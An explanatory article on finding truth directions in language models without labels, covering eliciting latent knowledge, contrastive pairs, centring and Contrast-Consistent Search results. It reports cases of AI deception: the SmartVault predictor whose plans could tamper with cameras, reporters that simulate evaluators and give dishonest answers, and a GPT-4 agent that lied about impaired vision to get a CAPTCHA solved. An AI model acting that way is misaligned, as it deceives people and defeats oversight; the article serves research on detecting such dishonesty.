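# Finding truth directions in language models without labels: what discriminant analysis, canonical correlation and contrastive PCA show

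## The problem, and the mathematics it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a statement, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers have found that activations differ systematically between true and false statements, and that much of the difference lies along a single direction in activation space, called a truth direction. Anyone with enough statements that people have labelled true or false can fit such a direction using ordinary statistics.

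A smaller group of methods uses no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best known of these, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS takes pairs of texts, exactly one of which must be true, and searches for a direction along which the two get opposite scores. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) rewrote most of that search as an eigenvalue problem, a standard problem in linear algebra. In that form, it belongs to the same family as linear discriminant analysis, canonical correlation analysis and contrastive principal component analysis.

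### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting from a model what it represents as true, even when its output is different. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a hypothetical security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and computes what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people judge to be good. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. To predict the footage correctly after the camera has been tampered with, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the camera no longer shows the room. People would reject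 the plan if they knew this, but they can't learn it from the footage.

One could add a second output, a reporter, to the predictor and train it on questions about simple situations that people can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain that this may fail because two different reporters would pass the training. One, the direct translator, puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The other, the human simulator, computes what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. If people label every training case correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same loss (the measure of error that training lowers), so the labels don't favour the translator. If people sometimes label wrongly, the simulator reproduces their mistakes and has the lower loss. The simulator gives the wrong answer where the footage would fool a person.

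Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent's own model of the world makes it the most probable answer. They call a variable latent if the people asking about it cannot observe it directly. The AI may be no more able to observe it than they are, just better at inferring it. For example, a drone's operator may receive the same laser-ranging data as the drone but be unable to interpret them.

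If the evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the most reward under all conditions simulates the evaluators and is dishonest. If they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training procedure that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce an agent that simulates them. The result concerns procedures that depend only on the agent's behaviour. A procedure that also examines activations need not be indifferent between these agents, and Friedl and colleagues list interpretability methods among the practical work they would like to see. The result therefore doesn't rule out probes, but it isn't evidence that they work.

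Burns and colleagues describe three ways in which training can reward language models for false text. A model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for engagement may learn to write text that is compelling but false, and a model rewarded for raters' approval may learn to make errors that the raters cannot detect. They think larger models will probably not solve this by themselves, because the problem comes from the training objective rather than the model's abilities. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, add that human feedback becomes less reliable as tasks become more complex. Some falsehoods are also plainly not caused by a lack of ability. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person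 to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. Its written reasoning included the plan to make up an excuse.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that a method for ELK can be useful without outperforming human judges, as long as its errors do not coincide with those of the human annotators and of the model's own output. But the method must find something that matches the human notion of truth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the original ELK report, described the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Friedl and colleagues set that difficulty aside by giving the agent and developers the same variables. Work on truth directions similarly assumes, on a small scale, that some feature of the activations corresponds to what people mean by "true".

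Evaluation is also difficult because nobody has a list of what a model represents as true. Experimenters usually compare a direction's classifications with the correct answers instead. This measures truthfulness rather than honesty, and high accuracy is evidence of honesty only where the model can be expected to have the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore built their main datasets from statements as simple as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

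### Linear probes and the truth direction

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B as its main model. This model has 32 layers, and its activation at each layer and token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers often take the activation at the last token of a statement, because the model's attention mechanism has by then gathered information from all the earlier tokens.

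Write h for an activation after subtracting the average over the dataset. A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of h. The weights form a vector w, and the probe computes

p = σ(w'h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The expression w'h is the sum of the coordinates of h, each multiplied by its matching weight. This sum is the score of h along w. The function σ maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the statement is true. With labels, one adjusts w until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, and Poulis and colleagues define the truth direction at a layer as the resulting w. They grade it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect direction has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every true statement scores below every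 false one, so the direction separates the two classes perfectly but points the wrong way.

One direction may be enough because neural networks often represent a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth is such a feature. They plotted activations of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B along the two directions of greatest variance, and on their simple datasets the true statements separated visibly from the false. Probes fitted to one dataset also classified statements from others. When they altered activations along such a direction mid-computation, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This last experiment is the strongest evidence, because a direction can separate two classes without playing any part in how the model processes them. In a theoretical analysis of a simplified model, *Emergence of Linear Truth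 Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that the trained solution separates true from false linearly if the model contains a normalisation step and the weights meet a mild condition, but does not if that step is missing.

More recent work has narrowed the claim. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, it was almost perfect on statements of that kind, but its AUROC on negated versions was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. The same procedure produced a probe that handled both kinds only in the middle layers. Truth became linearly readable later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts, and instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the directions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which studies small language models, reports that a probe free to use all dimensions has a larger advantage over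 the single axis when the model fails to produce more of the facts. A single truth direction is therefore a reasonable working assumption for plain factual statements that the model has learned, at a well-chosen layer, but not for other cases without testing.

### Variance, covariance and eigenvalues

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their signed distances from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

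The covariance matrix Σ of the activations contains the covariance between coordinates i and j in row i and column j, and the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal. The scores w'x of the activations x along any direction w have variance w'Σw, so once we have Σ, we can compute the variance along a new direction without going back to the data.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance. It maximises w'Σw over vectors w of length 1; without the limit on length one could raise the variance for ever by making w longer. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems*, derive the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ. One sets the derivative of w'Σw − λ(w'w − 1) to zero and gets

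Σw = λw.

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of Σ, which means the matrix stretches it without turning it, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by w' shows that λ equals the variance along w. The direction of greatest variance is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, called the top principal component.

Take two coordinates and a covariance matrix A with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). An eigenvalue λ must make the determinant of A − λI vanish, where I is the identity matrix:

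(5 − λ)(2 − λ) − 4 = λ² − 7λ + 6 = 0.

The solutions are 6 and 1. Putting λ = 6 into the first row gives −w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, so the top principal component points along (2, 1). The other eigenvector, along (1, −2), is at right angles to it.

Often plain variance is the wrong thing to maximise, because some directions vary a great deal for reasons of no interest. One then wants much of one kind of variation for each unit of another, and maximises the ratio

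w'Aw / w'Bw,

where B is a second matrix. The length of w no longer matters: as *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) shows for the case where B is the identity, a factor c in w cancels, and the same holds for any B. One may therefore fix w'Bw = 1, and the derivation that led to PCA now leads to

Aw = λBw.

This is the generalized eigenvalue problem. The eigenvalue is the value of the ratio, and the top eigenvector maximises it.

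Keep A as before and let B have rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so that the first coordinate has three times as much unwanted variation as the second. The condition on λ becomes

(5 − 3λ)(2 − λ) − 4 = 3λ² − 11λ + 6 = 0,

with solutions 3 and 2/3. For λ = 3 the first row reads −4w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, and the top eigenvector points along (1, 2). As a check, w'Aw is 21 and w'Bw is 7, and their ratio is 3. The old winner, (2, 1), manages only 30/13, about 2.3. So the change of denominator has swung the best direction from one that leans on the first coordinate to one that leans on the second, with A untouched. The second eigenvector, along (2, −3), is not at right angles to (1, 2) in the ordinary sense; the two satisfy w'Bu = 0 instead.

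All this requires B to be positive definite, meaning that w'Bw is above zero for every w except the zero vector. This condition often fails for activations. For example, 600 pairs of texts supply 1,200 activations, which cannot span a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the data do not vary along some directions, and the ratio is undefined there. Schouten and Bloem had the same problem in their study of CCS, and in one experiment they removed these directions before fitting the probe. Another common fix is to add a small multiple of the identity to B.

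Many familiar methods differ in their choice of A and B. *A D.C. Programming Approach to the Sparse Generalized Eigenvalue Problem* (2009) lists PCA, canonical correlation analysis and Fisher's discriminant analysis as instances of the same problem, and *A Decomposition Algorithm for the Sparse Generalized Eigenvalue Problem* (2018) writes each as a ratio.

- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which is Fisher's method, uses labels to find the direction along which the classes lie furthest apart relative to the spread within them.
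- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each of two datasets so that the scores along the two correlate as strongly as possible.
- Contrastive PCA finds directions with high variance in one dataset and low variance in another, with a weight α that sets how heavily the second counts.
- CCS fits a linear probe by gradient descent so that the two members of a pair get confident probabilities that sum to one.

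CCS differs from the other methods in this list because its loss is not a ratio of this kind, but it is related to them through two matrices.

### Sums and differences of pairs

A contrast pair consists of two texts that answer one question in opposite ways, so that one is true and the other false. Write x+ and x− for their activations, after subtracting from each group its own mean. Two matrices hold all that the eigenvalue methods use:

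S = Cov(x+) + Cov(x−)

M = Cov(x+, x−) + Cov(x−, x+)

Cov(x+) and Cov(x−) are ordinary covariance matrices. Cov(x+, x−) holds the covariances between coordinates of the first member and coordinates of the second. Cov(x−, x+) is its transpose, so their sum, M, is symmetric. Along a direction w, w'Sw is the variance of the first members' scores plus the variance of the second members' scores, and w'Mw is twice their covariance. If the members of a pair tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, w'Mw is negative.

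Now subtract one member from the other. Call their scores a and b. Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, averaging over the pairs gives Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b), which is w'Sw − w'Mw. For the sum, the last term changes sign. Both statements hold for every w, and hence for the matrices:

Cov(x+ − x−) = S − M

Cov(x+ + x−) = S + M

We can check this with four pairs. Suppose the first members score 3, 1, −1 and −3, and their partners score −1, −3, 3 and 1. Each group has variance 5, so the S term is 10. The covariance is −3, so the M term is −6. The differences are 4, 4, −4 and −4, and their variance is 16, which equals 10 + 6. The sums are 2, −2, 2 and −2, and their variance is 4, which equals 10 − 6.

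Schouten and Bloem take the expansion for differences from earlier work by Nora Belrose and colleagues and use it to compare methods that look different. The expansion shows that the differences can vary strongly along a direction w for two reasons. The members of a pair may oppose each other along w, which makes w'Mw negative, or the activations may vary a lot along w, which makes w'Sw large. Because S − M and S + M are both covariance matrices, neither can give a negative variance, so w'Mw always lies between −w'Sw and w'Sw.

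### An example with four features

Properties other than truth can always differ between the members of a pair. Any property that takes opposite values in the two members is a contrastive feature, and a method without labels has to distinguish truth from the other contrastive features. An invented model with four activation coordinates illustrates the problem. Each coordinate holds one feature, and the features are independent. Each feature has the same variance v in both members of the pair, and its values in the two members have correlation r.

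| Feature | Variance v | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | −0.9 |
| Sentiment | 2 | −0.8 |
| Topic | 10 | +0.7 |
| Faint feature | 0.01 | −0.99 |

The value for truth nearly reverses from one member of a pair to the other. Its correlation falls short of −1 because the invented model, like real ones, represents truth imperfectly. Sentiment reverses a little less reliably but varies twice as much, as might happen in a dataset where the wrong answer is often also more negative in tone. Topic is not contrastive, because both members of a pair are about the same thing and their values agree. It accounts for most of the variance in the activations. The faint feature reverses almost perfectly but varies very little.

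Because the features are independent, S and M are diagonal. Each feature contributes 2v to the diagonal of S and 2vr to that of M. The eigenvectors are then the four coordinate axes, whichever combination of S and M a method uses, so methods can differ only in which axis they rank first. In real activations, features can correlate and their directions need not be at right angles. The example also gives the reader the first column of the table, which no method without labels has.

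## Building the contrast pairs

The table in the four-feature example gave each feature's correlation between the two members of a pair, but with a real model these correlations depend on the texts. Whoever builds the dataset has to decide how the two texts differ, at which token to read the activations and how to centre them. Schouten and Bloem want the members of a pair to differ mainly, and ideally only, in the feature of interest, but each way of writing the pairs introduces a different unwanted feature.

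### Ways of writing a pair

Burns and colleagues take a question with a clear answer and write it out twice, once with each answer. "Is 22+59=237?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". Exactly one of the two texts is right, so they can build the pair without working out the sum. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, and for reviews they used "positive" and "negative". The two texts also differ in the answer word itself, and this unwanted difference is the same in every pair.

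One can also insert a negation, as in "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". This too requires no knowledge of the facts, but Francesco Vicidomini, in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gives two reasons to avoid it. Models represent polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) along a separate direction, so the difference between the two statements' representations mixes polarity with truth. The extra token also shifts every later token by one position, so the texts no longer match word for word.

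*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) kept the negation but balanced it between harmful and safe statements. The same precaution works for true and false ones. In each of the paper's 625 pairs, one statement negates the other. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so labeling every negated statement harmful would be right only about 53% of the time.

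Sadiekh and colleagues also built a control dataset by replacing every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". They compared the datasets using a contradiction score, which is high when a CCS probe accepts or rejects both statements in a pair. In the larger models, the score differed by 0.322 on average between the "not" and "ttt" versions, but by only 0.073 between the negated pairs and a dataset that included freely rephrased ones. An extra word in the sentence therefore doesn't explain what the probe found. However, they left out cases where the probe's accuracy was below 62.5%, so the comparison covers only cases where the method already worked to some extent.

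The third option is to change one content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini uses pairs of this kind. Both sentences are affirmative and share a template, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they have in common. However, the writer must know the facts. With "Yes" and "No", exactly one answer must logically be right, but someone who knew no astronomy could easily write two false sentences about the Sun. The changed word also varies from pair to pair, so it leaves no constant offset to subtract afterwards.

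### Which token to read

In most current language models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so one has to read activations at or after the point where the two texts diverge. Burns and colleagues read the last token. Some of their models had an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. For these models, they had to put both the question and the answer into the encoder before reading its activations, because the question alone would have given identical activations for both members of a pair.

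If the text ends with the answer, the last token is the word that differs. If a period follows, the last token is the same in both members of the pair, and any difference in its activation must come from earlier in the text. Schouten and Bloem tried both positions at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, comparing CCS with difference PCA, which takes the top principal component of x+ − x−. The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of their nine datasets. The CCS figures are medians over 30 random starts.

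| Dataset | CCS, answer | CCS, period | Difference PCA, answer | Difference PCA, period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 92 | 100 | 56 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 99 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 93 | 94 | 53 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |

CCS loses little accuracy at the period, while difference PCA falls almost to chance on three of the four datasets. The truth direction is still there, but something else varies more at the period and becomes the first principal component. The fourth component correctly classifies 94% of the comparisons, and the second correctly classifies 97% of the cities and 92% of the Amazon reviews.

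Using the answer token can confound the comparison, although these results seem to favour it. When a pair differs in a content word and has no final period, the last token is the changed word, so the difference mixes the model's assessment with the identity of the two words. Vicidomini measured this effect at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token and has not yet processed the sentence. With a period, the last token has the same vector in both members of the pair, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without one, the AUROC averaged 0.534 over six models.

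That excess is small, since a single AUROC on 250 pairs has a sampling error of about 0.022. The period had a much larger effect on the main result. With it, a probe that could use all dimensions beat the single axis by 0.094 AUROC on average. Without it, the gap shrank to 0.016, and in one model it was exactly zero. A researcher who left out the period would have concluded that a single direction holds nearly everything these models represent about truth. According to Vicidomini, the changed word takes up one direction of the embedding space, and the axis aligns with that direction. The axes fitted with and without the period were about 62 degrees apart (cosine 0.474).

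Burns and colleagues tested a different way to keep the answer away from the last token. They placed the label before the review, in a sentence saying that the following review expresses a positive (or negative) sentiment. The model was DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions. CCS reached 93.7% on Amazon reviews, about the same as with the label at the end, while a classifier built on the model's own outputs at that position reached 71.6%. In this test of one model on one easy task, CCS didn't need the answer word at the position it read.

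### Centring, and what it costs

For yes/no pairs, let s be +1 if "Yes" is the right answer and −1 if "No" is. A simple model of the two activations is

x+ = u + a + st/2

x− = u + b − st/2

Here u is whatever the two texts share, a and b are the effects of ending in "Yes" and in "No", and t is the offset between a true text and a false one. The difference is (a − b) + st. The first term is the same in every pair, so it doesn't indicate which answer is right, but it may well be larger than t. Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and the mean of the "No" texts from each "No" text. They also rescale each side by a single number, but they consider this step less important.

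Write m for the average of s over the dataset. The mean of the "Yes" side contains a, but it also contains mt/2, and the mean of the "No" side contains −mt/2. After centring, the difference is

(s − m)t.

The effect of the answer word is gone, and so is part of the truth signal. Because s² is always 1, the variance of s − m is 1 − m².

| "Yes" is right in | m | Truth variance left |
|---|---|---|
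| 50% of pairs | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

A mild imbalance has almost no effect on the variance along t. When "Yes" is right in 90% of pairs, nearly two thirds of that variance disappears, and another contrastive feature with a more even split can easily have more. Classification also becomes less reliable. Pairs where "Yes" is right now sit at +0.2 and the others at −1.8, so a little noise pushes many of the "Yes" pairs below the threshold at zero. If every pair has its true member first, s − m is zero throughout and no method can find t in the centred data.

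The lost part is in the difference between the two side means, which equals (a − b) + mt. Separating the two terms requires labels. Content-word pairs have no fixed answer words, so a − b is close to zero, and if the true member always comes first, the difference between the means is approximately t. This mean-difference direction is usable, but it depends on someone having known which member of each pair was true.

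*Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, describes this loss in working software. The repeng library computes steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The post describes pairing one fixed prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", with prompts about a list of other words. The average difference then carries the concept of oceans, and the library's PCA subtracts that average. At every layer, the direction it returned had a cosine of 1.000 with the top principal component of the other prompts alone. Directions computed from two halves of the data agreed at only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the plain difference of means.

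Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing the labels in all their datasets, which requires having labels. Without labels, one can often get close to m = 0 through the design of the questions. For comparisons, one can ask both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", so that "Yes" is right exactly half the time. For questions with two options, one can randomize the order of the options.

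Centring gives the "Yes" and "No" texts the same average score along every direction, so no linear probe can score all the "Yes" texts above its threshold and all the "No" texts below it. A nonlinear probe can still separate them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks with the CCS loss on statements and their negations. Despite the normalisation, these probes consistently learned to detect which statement in each pair contained the negation, and so reached a low loss without representing truth.

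Even a linear probe can pick up features that depend on both the answer word and the question. Suppose half the questions are about films and half about books, and the model has a feature that is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No" after a film question, with the signs reversed after a book question. The feature averages zero over the "Yes" answers and over the "No" answers, so centring doesn't remove it, and the probe can pick it up because it takes opposite values in every pair. Centring separately for films and for books would remove it. Burns and colleagues centre separately for each prompt wording and each dataset, and Schouten and Bloem mention later work that finds clusters of activations automatically and normalises within them.

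### Swapping the members of a pair

With content-word pairs there is no answer word to remove, and one can leave the differences uncentred. The result then doesn't depend on which member comes first. Vicidomini states this as a lemma, and the proof is short. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations of pair i, and let D be the matrix with these differences as its rows. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of D yields a set of directions, its right singular vectors, which are the eigenvectors of

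D'D = Σ dᵢdᵢ'.

The top eigenvector of Σ dᵢdᵢ' is the unit vector w that maximises Σ (w'dᵢ)², the sum of the squared scores. Swapping the members of pair i turns dᵢ into −dᵢ. Since (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)' = dᵢdᵢ', the matrix and its eigenvectors don't change, so the procedure returns the same axis however the members of each pair are ordered.

PCA subtracts the average difference d̄ first. Its matrix, apart from a constant factor, is

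Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dᵢ − d̄)' = D'D − n d̄d̄',

where n is the number of pairs. The first term ignores the order within pairs but d̄ does not, because it is an average of vectors whose signs the order determines. Take four differences with truth in the first coordinate and some other feature in the second: (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The matrix D'D has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the top singular vector is the truth axis. The average is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). PCA therefore returns the other feature. Now swap the members of the last two pairs, which gives (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). The average becomes zero, PCA and the SVD use the same matrix, and both return the truth axis.

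With content-word pairs, one should therefore either leave the differences uncentred or put the members of each pair in random order before centring. Yes/no pairs need a fixed order, with "Yes" always on the same side. If they were shuffled, the offset would be a − b in some pairs and b − a in others, so its average would be close to zero and centring would leave almost all of it in the data.

The same argument applies to the matrices S and M. If one subtracts a single mean from all the activations, swapping the two members of a pair changes neither matrix, because both members enter each matrix in the same way. The order matters only if one subtracts a separate mean for each side.

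An uncentred SVD weights each pair by the squared length of its difference, so a few pairs with very large differences could determine the axis. Vicidomini checked for this in four models by scaling all differences to equal length and refitting the axis. The new axes had cosines between 0.966 and 0.984 with the old ones, and the AUROC rose by at most 0.016.

### Where supervision enters

Human knowledge of the answers can enter when someone writes the pairs, when the method fits a direction, and when someone decides which end of the direction means "true". Vicidomini distinguishes these steps and describes the axis as label-free up to its sign, given the pairs, rather than unsupervised. For example, someone has to know what the Sun is to write the pair "star" and "planet". This matters for eliciting latent knowledge, where the questions of interest are ones people can't answer. People can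 still write yes/no pairs for those questions, because they only need to know that each question has a definite answer.

The fitting uses no labels within pairs, by the lemma above, but the choices around it may. Vicidomini reads the axis at the layer with the highest AUROC on the training data, which requires labels. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default and kept the training run with the lowest loss out of ten, which requires no labels. The fitting cannot determine the sign, a single bit, because w and −w solve the same eigenvalue problem. Burns and colleagues settled it by reporting the better of the two accuracies on the test set.

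## Fitting a consistency probe

Once the pairs are centred, CCS needs a loss that is low for a truth direction and high for most other directions. Burns and colleagues base this loss on a rule of logic. If "Yes" is right with probability p, then "No" is right with probability 1 − p, so a probe that reads truth from activations should give the two members of a pair probabilities that add up to one.

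### The loss and the decision rule

The probe computes p = σ(w'x + b) for each centred activation x, where b is a constant called the bias. Write p+ and p− for its outputs on the two members of a pair. The loss for the pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p+ + p− − 1)²

confidence = min(p+, p−)²

The consistency term is zero when the probabilities for the two texts in a pair add up to one. A probe could meet this condition by assigning 0.5 to every text. The second term penalizes that solution, because it is zero only when at least one text in the pair has probability 0. The consistency term is still needed, because a probe that assigns 0 to every text would also make the second term zero.

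Training and prediction then go as follows:

1. Start from a random w of length 1.
2. Average the loss over all training pairs and adjust w and b by gradient descent for 1,000 rounds.
3. Repeat from ten random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss.
4. For each question, average p+ and 1 − p−, and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose a probe with no bias gives a "Yes" text the score 1.5 and its "No" partner the score −1. Then p+ is 0.818 and p− is 0.269. Their sum is 1.087, so the consistency term is 0.0075. The confidence term is 0.072 and the total is 0.080, compared with 0.25 for a probe that outputs 0.5 for both texts. The average in step 4 is (0.818 + 0.731) / 2 = 0.774, so the answer is "Yes", provided that someone has identified the positive end of the direction as "true".

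The method needs several starts because its loss is not convex, so gradient descent can end in different places depending on where it begins. The same pair shows this. Reversing w gives probabilities of 0.182 and 0.731 and a loss of 0.041. Both w and −w have a lower loss than the zero vector halfway between them, where the loss is 0.25. Other features that reverse within pairs can add low points.

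The probe answers "Yes" when the average in step 4 exceeds 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that this happens exactly when p+ is larger than p−, which means when w'(x+ − x−) is positive. Neither the bias nor the length of w affects the answer. If the scores for x+ and x− were 4 and 2, the probe would rate both texts as probably true and still answer "Yes". CCS therefore only has to order the two members of each pair correctly, without finding a threshold that separates all true texts from all false ones.

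The outputs are therefore also poor probabilities. Tripling w in the example cuts the loss from 0.080 to 0.004 without changing any answer. Fry and colleagues compared probes on the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, using the yes/no dataset BoolQ. The encoder probe gave more confident outputs but was right 52% of the time, while the decoder probe gave outputs close to 0.5 and was right 98% of the time.

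### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, inference, story endings and common sense. They compared it with two other classifiers. Calibrated zero-shot compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, with the threshold shifted so that half the predictions go each way. Logistic regression is a linear probe fitted with labels, which they treat as an upper bound. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

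| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat zero-shot by four points on average, but more than half of that gain came from T5, and CCS did worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. The accuracy of CCS depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for zero-shot. Probes also transferred between tasks. One fitted to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so CCS had not merely learned which answer was more common in its training data. Difference PCA, which needs no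 gradient descent, came close with 70.1%.

In experiments by Fry and colleagues on five datasets and three models similar to these, CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy and random directions averaged 63.9%, so the CCS result is less impressive than its distance from 50% suggests. Random directions score well above 50% partly because each one is given whichever of its two signs is more accurate, which can never yield less than 50%. Some datasets are also so easy for a model that many directions are somewhat predictive of the answer.

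The experiment closest to eliciting latent knowledge used a misleading prefix. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of questions with absurd answers, such as one that gives human life expectancy as 10 years. In UnifiedQA, this lowered calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the probe recovered knowledge the output no longer expressed, but the prefix had little effect on the other models, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect to the misleading one. UnifiedQA's accuracy may therefore have dropped because the input was unusual rather than because the model imitated falsehoods. The result also depended on which activations they used. CCS accuracy held up in the encoder but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the decoder, which is closer to the output. They didn't test any model that was actively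 deceiving someone.

### Newer models

The fitting procedure has barely changed since then. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements that models make up, includes CCS with the original loss, uses that loss to choose among restarts, and uses labels only to set the sign. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) provide a maintained implementation, *CCS-Lib*, with a faster optimiser, L-BFGS. The local minimum it reaches still depends on where it starts.

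CCS gets modest results on harder tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ran it on Llama 3.1 models. It reached 67% at judging solutions to school maths problems, 63% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 53% at picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies. These figures are for the best layer and the better sign, so accuracy should be lower when there are no labels to choose them with. Their own method, which also uses no human labels, reached 77%, 91% and 68%. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other, then fine-tunes the model on them. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning adjusts far more than a single vector. Still, the 28-point gap on TruthfulQA means that the model could distinguish many answers that CCS could not, though perhaps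 not along one direction.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted CCS 100 times at the middle layer of Gemma 3 27B. In 70 runs, the probe correctly classified at least 90% of easy held-out questions about general facts. They then placed a long conversation before the questions, such as a role-play in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. Many of the 70 good probes then scored below chance even on general facts unrelated to the conversation. Probes fitted with labels kept most of their accuracy on those facts.

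The accuracy of CCS also depends on the layer. Sadiekh and colleagues fitted it at every layer of 16 models to separate harmful statements from safe ones. It reached an accuracy of 75% or more at 28% of layers in models with at least two billion parameters, but at only 1.6% of layers in smaller models.

Canavan and colleagues trained CCS on Llama 3.1 8B using maths solutions that were either all correct or all incorrect. Training only on correct solutions made CCS considerably worse, but training only on incorrect ones did no harm and sometimes helped. The first result fits the earlier account of centring, in which no truth signal survives if all the training pairs have the same right answer, but the second doesn't. The offset between true and false texts may vary in size from pair to pair, in which case centring removes only its average. That would explain why some signal survives, but not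 why it survives only for incorrect solutions.

### Where the answer depends on the start

Schouten and Bloem's experiments on Llama-2-7B, with 30 random starts per dataset, also show how much the accuracy depends on the start. The standard deviation was at most one percentage point on number comparisons, cities, Spanish–English translations and Amazon reviews, and larger on the other five datasets. The table gives mean accuracies and standard deviations in per cent.

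| Dataset | Answer token | Period |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank (science inferences) | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA (the likelier cause or effect) | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE (does a conclusion follow from a text?) | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

The averages hide large differences between runs. On SNLI at the answer token, single runs ranged from 49% to 90% with a median of 86%, so most starts worked well but the worst was useless. On COPA the best run reached 68% but the median was only 55%, so the activations contain a better direction than most starts find. Keeping the run with the lowest loss helps only if lower loss goes with higher accuracy, and checking that requires labels.

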